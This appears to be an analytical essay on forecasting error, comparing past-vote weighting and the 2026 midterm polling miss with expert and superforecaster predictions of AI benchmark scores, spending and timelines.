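Suppose the last election was a tie, and a poll reaches 1,000 people who voted in it. Of these, 540 say they voted Democratic and 460 Republican. To restore the tie, the pollster counts each past Democratic voter as 500/540, or 0.93 of a person, and each past Republican voter as 500/460, or 1.09. If 5 per cent of the past Democratic voters and 10 per cent of the past Republican voters have since switched sides, weighting cuts the Democratic lead from about 12 points to 5.

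If the sample had 460 Republican voters because Republicans dislike answering polls, the weighting has removed a 7-point error. The task force's trial suggests that weighting often reduces this kind of error. Raw samples from 2024 were 8.6 points too favourable to Democrats on average. Weighting by demographics cut the error to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote cut it to 3.4 in the samples that had recorded that vote.

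But the same step can introduce errors in several ways, including when turnout shifts. Suppose past Republican voters are unenthusiastic this time, and the people who vote split 53 to 47 in favour of past Democratic voters. The Democrats then win by 10 points, and a poll that weights its likely voters to match the old tie is 5 points off. The shortage of Republicans in the raw sample partly reflected who would vote, and weighting removed that signal.

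Weighting by past vote can also cause errors because some people who regret a vote no longer report it. In *Total Recall Bias*, a study published by the polling organisation State Navigate before the 2026 election, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting argue that a disproportionate number of Trump's 2024 voters had stopped saying that they voted for him. Suppose a perfectly representative sample has 500 past voters for each party, and the same switching as before gives the Democrats a true lead of 5 points. If 20 of the Republicans who have switched now claim that they did not vote last time, the pollster finds only 480 past Republican voters and weights them up to 500. Those 480 are more loyal than the original 500, so the measured Democratic lead shrinks to about 3 points. Nuttycombe and colleagues put the real effect at about 2 points on the national margin, or 1 on a more cautious estimate.

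Their main example is the 2025 election for governor of Virginia. Among polls that published their respondents' recalled 2024 vote, the average matched Virginia's actual 2024 result. According to the exit poll, people who voted in 2025 had favoured Harris by 11.7 points, about 6 points more than the state as a whole. State Navigate weighted by party identification instead and came within 0.3 points of the exit poll's figure. This is State Navigate's account of its own method's success, but the exit poll provides an outside check.

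Past-vote weighting also fails when the voters who answer polls differ from those who do not, as may have happened with Trump's supporters in 2020, and it does not help with people who did not vote last time. In 2020, the 22 state polls that weighted by past vote were no more accurate than the rest. But pollsters chose their own methods and nobody ran the same polls both ways, so those 22 might have done worse without the weighting.

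Past-vote weighting ties a poll to the last election. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (July 2026) tested the effect of using newer party identification data in its own poll. The country had moved about 4 points towards the Democrats on that measure in a year, but the newer data moved the poll's margin by only about 2 points because weighting by the 2024 vote limited the shift.

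Pew Research Center began weighting by past vote in June 2025. In *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, it explains that its polls understated Trump again in 2024 even though they were already weighted by party. Pew reports that the change has a small effect overall but makes some results slightly more Republican, which is the direction polls needed to move, judging by the previous three presidential elections.

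### Polls that agree without copying

Polls of the closest states agreed more closely in 2024 than in 2020 or 2016. The standard deviation of their margins within a state averaged 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. If each poll interviews 800 people, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Some observers therefore suspected herding, in which pollsters adjust their results, or hold back unusual ones, to avoid standing apart from their competitors. Herding may make a pollster look more accurate, but its poll adds little to an average because it mostly repeats what other polls have already found.

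Pasek and colleagues used the order in which polls appeared to test for herding. A pollster can copy only results that are already public, so if firms were herding, each new poll should be closer to the average of other firms' polls from the seven days before it than to the average from the seven days after. The task force found no such difference overall, and only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier results.

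Weighting by past vote can produce the same agreement without any copying. Once a pollster weights the sample to fixed shares of past Democratic and Republican voters, it no longer matters if the sample happens to include too many of either. The remaining chance error comes from people who switch sides and people who did not vote last time. With the switching rates in the example above, and evenly divided new voters making up 15 per cent of the sample, the spread between polls of 800 people falls from 3.5 points to about 2.2. The task force also reweighted the raw samples to one common set of targets and got about as much agreement as the pollsters had.

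This removes random error, which averaging would have removed anyway, but leaves any shared error. Polls that use similar targets will agree whether those targets are right or wrong.

### November 2026: the error changes direction

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 by more than the polls indicated. They gained nine Senate seats, for a majority of 56 to 44, and won the national House vote by a wide margin. Many people had expected the polls to overstate Democratic support. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the journalist Marc Novicoff on Democratic voters who saw good polls and "braced for disappointment" because they remembered 2016 and 2024.

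Early analyses agree on the direction of the error but differ somewhat on its size. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, combined polls of the national House vote with polls of individual House, Senate and governor's races where at least 95 per cent of votes had been counted. Democrats finished an average of 3.5 points ahead of their polls. Since 1998 the usual miss, in either direction, has been about 2.8 points. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. If errors were independent across states and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of Democrats beating their polls in at least 18 of 22 races would be about 0.2 per cent.

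*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026), published by Pew Research Center on 6 November, compared three sets of polling averages with the votes counted by 4 November in 27 races for senator and governor. Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of the 27 races, and by about 4 points on average, according to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026). The clearest exception was the race for governor of Pennsylvania, where the polls overstated the Democrat's lead by less than 3 points.

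Some pollsters largely avoided the error. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares five organisations' final polls in six close Senate races. Their average absolute errors ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. AtlasIntel came second with 2.4 points, though the ranking is rough because not every organisation polled all six races. Its final national poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points. AtlasIntel had also done well in 2024, when most polls erred the other way, so a constant lean towards one party cannot explain its record.

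### Was 2026 worse than 2016?

Morris ranks the 2026 polling miss as the fourth-largest since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. The news site Axios ranked it as larger than the 2016 miss. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) compares the Democrats' lead of 8.9 points in the final polling average for the national House vote with their projected lead of about 13, a gap of about 4 points.

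The two analyses differ mainly in what they count. Axios uses only the national vote, which makes 2026 look much worse than 2016. National polls did badly in 2026, but in 2016 they overstated Hillary Clinton's margin by only 1.3 points. Morris also counts individual races, which polls missed by 3.2 to 3.3 points in 2026, less than they missed the national vote. Including such races makes 2016 look worse, because the state polls failed that year. Even then, it is uncertain which year had the larger error. AAPOR's 2024 report puts the 2016 error across all offices at 3.1 points, below Morris's 3.5 for 2026, although the report averages individual polls and Morris compares polling averages with results. Rothschild also warns that midterm and presidential years are hard to compare.

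The date of each analysis matters too, because western states count many votes late and those votes favoured Democrats. Pew's review found Democrats ahead by about 12 points in the national House vote, based on the votes available on 5 November. Axios projected a lead of 13 points, and by 13 November Morris expected about 14. The polling average stayed at about 9, so the apparent miss grew from 3 points to 5 within ten days. None of these analyses used a final certified count. *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) rejects the claim that 2026 was the worst general election ever for polls, and none of these figures supports that claim.

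### Likely-voter models or corrections for earlier misses

Morris attributes most of the 2026 error to likely-voter models, arguing that pollsters interviewed the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. The evidence comes from a poll by Morris's own publication, which weighted all adults to match the 2024 result, a 1.5-point win for Trump, but did not require likely voters to match it too. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favoured Harris by 5.2 points in 2024. The Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in 2026, found a similar Harris lead of about 5 points. In Morris's September and October polls, definite voters favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected Democratic margin of 14 points.

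Morris then checked whether his poll had missed people who switched sides. In his poll, 9 per cent of definite voters who had backed Trump in 2024 now supported Democrats, compared with 7 per cent in The Voter Poll. The two surveys gave identical figures for Harris voters. This makes it unlikely that nonresponse explains the error in Morris's poll, but it is weaker evidence about other pollsters' samples. The Voter Poll is also a survey and may have its own errors. Across the public polls, Morris found that likely-voter models that relied most heavily on people's voting history tended to do worst. Morris and Nir add that many new and infrequent voters took part, and they defend weighting by past vote.

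Others, including Rothschild, raise the possibility that pollsters' years of effort to reach Republicans missing from their samples contributed to the new miss. In October the *Washington Post* had warned that polls tuned to the 2024 electorate could understate Democrats if Trump's voters stayed at home. A Pew survey that autumn suggested they might. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found Democrats 8 points ahead among registered voters, and their supporters were 17 points more likely than Republicans' to be extremely motivated to vote.

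Keeter notes that Democratic supporters were also more willing to answer polls. A pollster who saw too many Democrats in a 2026 sample had good reason to treat it as the old nonresponse problem and weight them down. That would have made a 2020 poll more accurate, but in 2026 some of the enthusiasm that led Democrats to answer polls also led them to vote, so weighting the sample to match the 2024 electorate removed real information about turnout.

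The two explanations overlap more than has been argued. The Voter Poll's figures allow an estimate of how much turnout mattered. Trump's 2024 voters backed Republicans by 91 to 7 per cent, and Harris's backed Democrats by 97 to 2. If all 2024 voters had returned at the same rate, Democrats would have led among them by about 4 points. If Harris's voters outnumbered Trump's by 5 points, as in the actual electorate, the lead would be about 10. Each point of error in an electorate's past-vote margin therefore shifts the Democratic lead by about 0.9 points. People who had skipped 2024 favoured Democrats by 71 to 25, and if they made up a little over a tenth of voters, the lead would reach 14.

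Nuttycombe and colleagues had collected the recalled 2024 vote from other pollsters' surveys since September. On average it was 2.2 points more Democratic than the 2024 result, while the electorate that turned out was about 6.5 points more Democratic. That 4.3-point difference would change the Democratic lead by almost 4 points, about the size of the miss. The calculation is rough, because only about half of the polls published their recalled vote and they covered different places, but it suggests that the average poll assumed an electorate too similar to that of 2024. Pollsters could have done this by using a likely-voter model that relied on old voting habits, or by weighting likely voters to the old result. To tell which, researchers would need the pollsters' raw data, so that they could apply each pollster's adjustments one at a time.

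Morris's poll shows that weighting by past vote need not cause the error if the pollster weights all adults to the previous election's result and lets the likely voters differ from it. This method does not fully address recall bias, which distorts the weights even when the pollster applies them to all adults. But recall bias would account for only an estimated 1 to 2 points, leaving more than half of the miss in the national vote unexplained.

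In 2024 most pollsters assumed an electorate like that of 2020, but the actual one was more Republican. Many seem to have assumed in 2026 that the electorate would look like that of 2024, and it turned out more Democratic. The shared assumption that voters will resemble those in the last presidential election can therefore produce errors in either direction. Weighting by education was a sound repair, but polls still underestimated Republicans in two more presidential elections. The error reversed after pollsters adopted political weighting, though the midterm electorate might have reversed it anyway.

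Correcting the 2026 polls for the previous miss would have made them less accurate. The 2024 polls were 2.7 points too favourable to Democrats. Subtracting that from the 2026 average, an 8.9-point Democratic lead, gives a forecast of 6.2 points. Democrats won by about 14 points, so the correction would have increased the error from about 5 points to nearly 8. Forecasters of AI progress run the same risk when they revise after a miss.

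## Forecasts made from 2022 to 2024: experts who underestimated AI progress

By the summer of 2022, forecasters had already underestimated AI progress in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had set up a year earlier with the forecasting company Hypermind. They predicted the best score that any system would reach on each of four benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. On the first date, two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals. They had expected the best score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, to rise from 44 to 57 per cent, but it rose to 68. Their forecast was also far too low for MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Steinhardt's own predictions had been worse than theirs.

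Four benchmarks over one year were limited evidence for routinely adjusting forecasts toward faster progress, because they could not show whether forecasters had a lasting bias or progress that year was unusually fast. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak signs of the opposite error, with users expecting more progress than occurred.

### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. About half were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or risks to human survival in general.

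The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. According to Hadshar, who later compared the forecasts with a model of AI progress, participants therefore went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On questions about quantities, they gave a single best guess and a range of values with a probability for each. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

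By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions concerned AI systems' results on difficult tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
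| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a test score, the figure is presumably the chance of a result at least as high as the real one. Over many unrelated questions, a well-calibrated group's figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, with an average of 50. All eight figures in the table are below 50, and all are 25 or lower except the one for the experts' QuALITY forecast, which was hardly a miss.

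The organisers had picked one group for its track record and the other for its knowledge of the subject. The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of two to four, but both were too low on every test. Combining them would not have helped much. For the Olympiad, their mean is about 5 per cent.

An unforeseeable breakthrough could also have made everyone's forecasts miss in the same direction. But some evidence suggests that a better forecast was possible in 2022. Experts with access to the same public information gave these results at least twice the probability that superforecasters did, and the first year's miss in Steinhardt's contest became known while the tournament was still running. The four tests are also not independent evidence, since one better model can raise the scores on all of them.

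### Why the forecasts were low together

Four months of discussion did not remove the error. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views on threats to humanity, despite incentives to share their best arguments. On the narrower question of AI spending, the experts did change their forecasts, but in the wrong direction.

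Forecasters estimated how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The experts' estimates started well above the superforecasters' and fell during the discussion, while the superforecasters' rose slightly. The final medians for 2024 were $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts. Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated that the largest training run had already cost about $60 million in 2023. Discussion brought the two groups closer together, but probably at too low a level.

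The written arguments Hadshar collected explain why so many people forecast low numbers. Several teams thought spending had stopped growing, and one wrote that "training cost seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure" for a few years. Others mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or a shortage of text to train on. Another argument was based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model whose 2022 results suggested that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. One team concluded that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

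None of these arguments was foolish. They all relied on public information, so the teams could make similar errors without copying one another.

The forecasters also had a reason to distrust trend lines. One team calculated that if a published trend in spending had continued, the largest experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies, so the trend had clearly broken. On a question about how quickly the computing needed to train an image-recognition system would fall, a team remarked that fast rates of improvement "usually revert to the mean". Expecting this is sensible for many of the quantities that superforecasters deal with, but if a whole crowd expects it in a field where fast growth continues, their forecasts will all be too low.

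Hadshar's comparison also shows how much a low forecast can affect estimates that depend on it. Epoch's Direct Approach model uses forecasts of spending, algorithmic improvement and other quantities to estimate the arrival of transformative AI, defined as AI that makes world output in one year at least 15 per cent higher than in any earlier year. Replacing Epoch's default inputs with the tournament's forecasts changes the estimate by decades.

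| | Epoch's defaults | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

Spending growth makes the most difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because Epoch drew on research that did not exist when the tournament closed. The forecasters' growth rates also come from predictions that run to 2050, by which time they may reasonably have expected a slowdown. The participants also did not believe the model, so correcting their inputs alone would not have corrected their views. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave 3.75 per cent. For experts,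 the figures were 65 and 16 per cent.

### The same people expected too much from hydrogen

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. Shifting all their forecasts towards faster progress would therefore not have corrected them. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million by superforecasters and 0.60 million by experts.

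Both groups also erred in the same direction on the climate forecasts, but that direction was opposite to their AI errors. Applying a correction learned from the AI questions to every technology would have made the climate forecasts worse, much as correcting the 2026 election polls for the 2024 miss would have made them worse. Even a correction for AI alone is based on only a few years of results.

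Across all 38 questions, the Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. If individual scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move a typical participant from the middle of the field to ahead of about 84 per cent of it. For the median to gain this much, much of the error on a typical question must have been specific to individual forecasters.

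This fits with the AI misses, because forecasters' errors are more correlated on some subjects than on others. A crowd can be worth many independent forecasters on a question about a bioweapon attack but hardly more than one on a question about the MATH benchmark. A single accuracy score over all subjects hides that difference. Someone who trusted the median forecast on AI because of its good overall record would have been relying on its performance on other topics.

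The median forecast did not beat trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change. There was weak evidence that it beat a "no-change" rule, which predicts that things will stay as they are. Individual forecasters did not beat either method. The Institute explains that many of the 38 questions suited these methods because they concerned either unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

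The comparison covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the rise in AI scores. On the spending question, the forecast would have depended on the choice of trend. One line led to $200 billion, while the flat costs of the previous few years led to about $10 million. Two forecasters who both extrapolate can therefore miss in opposite directions, in which case averaging their forecasts can cancel some of the error.

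### What expertise added

Across all 38 questions, subject expertise made almost no difference to accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a statistically insignificant gap. Superforecasters and domain experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

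The experts were clearly less wrong about AI than the superforecasters. On average, they gave the four results a probability of 24.6 per cent, two and a half times the superforecasters' 9.7 per cent. They may have known something the superforecasters did not, such as how much a larger model or a better training method could still raise a score.

The climate questions suggest that experts may have done better on AI because of optimism rather than knowledge. They also expected more progress than superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture, and that made them less accurate. If specialists tend to be optimistic about the technologies in their own field, they will look well informed when a technology does well and naive when it does not. A handful of questions is too few to separate knowledge from optimism. Hadshar also notes that there were few AI specialists, so a few individuals could have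 shifted the group's figures considerably.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would help them judge whose long-term views deserved more trust. Karger and colleagues found that specialists were much more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-term threats to humanity, especially AI. If the more pessimistic participants had been better at the near-term questions, that would have counted in their favour.

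Before any outcomes were known, the organisers could only measure how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The participants who scored best gave the lowest estimates of the risk from AI. This pattern did not hold once outcomes were known. The Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

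This result favors neither side, and it is only weak evidence that accuracy on these questions is unrelated to judgment about the long term. With only 38 questions, many of them easy, luck plays a large part in each person's score, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero. The questions also cover bioweapons and renewable energy as well as AI, while the dispute is mainly about AI.

The next group of questions will settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The two groups again differed widely, with superforecasters giving this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent.

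### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament had few AI specialists, but AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed hundreds or thousands of them at a time since 2016. The respondents have all published at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' main question is when AI will reach "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It combines the answers into a single year by which the chance of this is 50 per cent. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the 2016 and 2022 figures in the table, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the 2023 figure.

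| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Nobody can score these dates yet. The expected date barely moved in the six years after 2016, then moved 12 years closer (13 by the later paper's count) in the single year after the 2022 survey, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Thousands of researchers saw the same products and revised in the same direction. We can't tell from the dates alone whether they overreacted to a striking product or belatedly corrected an error they had shared for years.

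The surveys also show how a question's wording can affect every answer. In 2023, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, they gave 2116, 69 years later. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be almost the same. AI Impacts reports that both dates also moved by one to five decades between the two surveys. The headline figure leaves out the answers about occupations, as AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022, and including them would make it later.

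The analysts' choices also matter. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that, to get one date from thousands of such answers, analysts first fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgment, and a questionable choice in either would affect the answer for the whole sample.

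Nonresponse, the main suspected cause of the 2020 election polling errors, may also have biased surveys of AI researchers. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who do not worry about AI risks probably ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues took steps to limit this bias and tested for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

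A surplus of optimists among the respondents, however, would make the expected dates too early. If researchers have been predicting dates that are too late, nonresponse would have hidden part of their error and could not have caused it.

### An unsolved problem by 2054

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024, and 1,580 researchers took part (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, AI seems to have solved one of them, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes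 that formal validation could take several years. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

If the solution holds, the median date was 28 years too late, but the gap in years exaggerates how surprised a respondent should have been. A person who gives even odds of a solution by 2054 does not rule out one in 2026. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, even odds by 2054 imply about a 4 per cent chance within the first 21 months, close to the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent for the Olympiad. Most people probably expect the chance to rise as AI improves, which would make the implied figure lower.

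The early date also limits what we can learn from the direction of the errors. Every respondent who expected a solution to take more than 21 months was bound to be too late, so it is not remarkable in itself that nearly everyone erred in the same direction. The size of the median forecast's error does count against the researchers, as does the fact that the same community had already seen AI beat expectations on MATH.

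The median also conceals how much the experts disagreed. In a 2025 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. A spread this wide does not necessarily protect the average from error. When an event happens soon after the forecasts are made, no estimate can be much too early, so there are no large early errors to offset the late ones. The more cautious forecasts then pull the average further from what happened. In such a case, the best use of the disagreement would have been to ask the experts at 81 per cent or more what they knew.

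## Forecasts made since late 2024, set against results

By the end of 2024, AI test scores had beaten expectations for several years, so forecasters had a chance to correct for the earlier misses. Around the turn of the year, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter, invited people to forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025, and 421 took part.

Most respondents came from X or the newsletter, so they were neither typical forecasters nor typical experts. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73 per cent had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

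| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
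| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two measures, too low on three and too high on two, so their misses were not all in the same direction. A fixed correction towards faster progress would have improved the Cybench forecast and worsened the SWE-bench forecast.

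Within a single question, however, their errors did move together. Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result, and between 111 and 149 gave a usable one on each question. If their errors had been unrelated and their ranges the right width, about 80 per cent of the ranges would have contained the result on every question, give or take 8 points. The actual share went from 58 per cent on revenue to 87 on SWE-bench. Overconfidence alone would have pushed the share below 80 everywhere, and it was above 80 on three questions. (The OSWorld share probably refers to an earlier result of 66.3 per cent, which Epoch AI later corrected.)

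### Why the 421 missed where they did

A few dozen participants explained their forecasts in writing. On Cybench, many thought AI companies would withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. Everyone who accepted this plausible argument made the same mistake. On SWE-bench, participants argued that companies tuned their models to the benchmark and that scores climb fastest in the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81 per cent.

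The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 per cent. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30 per cent below the eventual result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 per cent above it. The announcement moved the later group's forecasts together, and the overall median fell between the two.

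On revenue, the organisers gave all participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times, which would give almost $22 billion from the correct figure, so the starting figure may account for about two fifths of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since many participants expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8 times.

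The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, on which participants did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Three ratings by one company are very little evidence, though.

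People who thought human-level AI was close gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. Progress was fast that year, but they scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions, by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Its members are AI scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the Institute puts the same questions to a sample of the public. It sends out a new set of questions about once a month. For a quantity such as a test score, panellists give a range of values for several future dates and explain their reasons. The Institute repeats some questions to see how the same people change their minds.

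The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with what has happened since. The LiveCodeBench forecast is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the task-length forecasts are from the same institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The remaining rows are from Todd, a panel member.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
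|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Most below Todd's own 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Longest task that AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
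| Work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

The errors on the list are all underestimates, unlike those in the AI Digest survey, which went in both directions. This is partly because of timing, as with the researchers' date of 2054 for an unsolved mathematics problem. Most of the forecasts on the list are for the end of 2026, and until then events can only show that a forecast was too low. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue could still turn out to be too high.

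The LiveCodeBench miss looks worse than it was. The median expert expected the score to reach 33 per cent at the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it just after the survey closed. But a reader of the Institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 percentage points. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one problem, and they had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The resolution rule also counts against the forecasters, because it uses the best score even if models do worse on later sets of problems. Still, Todd puts the best score at 53 per cent by the end of 2025, which is too far above 14 per cent to be explained by luck on one or two problems.

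FrontierMath is the more informative case because two different groups forecast it. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest participants expected 40 per cent by the end of that year. LEAP panellists had several more months of evidence but gave a lower number for a date a year later. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, forecast 32 per cent for the end of 2026.

The two crowds differ just as much on the long term, so each crowd's median reflects who answered as much as it reflects AI. LEAP's median expert thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters. Half the AI Digest participants chose 2030 or earlier, even though their target is harder, since it seems to include physical work and LEAP's does not.

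LEAP's members have since moved towards the AI Digest view. In LEAP's first wave and again in spring 2026, the Institute asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

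The participants are the same people, so a change in membership can't explain the shift. About three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 per cent rose and 11 per cent fell by more than one level.

### What a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes means

LEAP's forecast of task length uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to complete most of them. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

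chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, T is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. T is called the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80 per cent, so it is shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. These imply a k of about 0.8 and success on about two thirds of tasks that take a person one hour.

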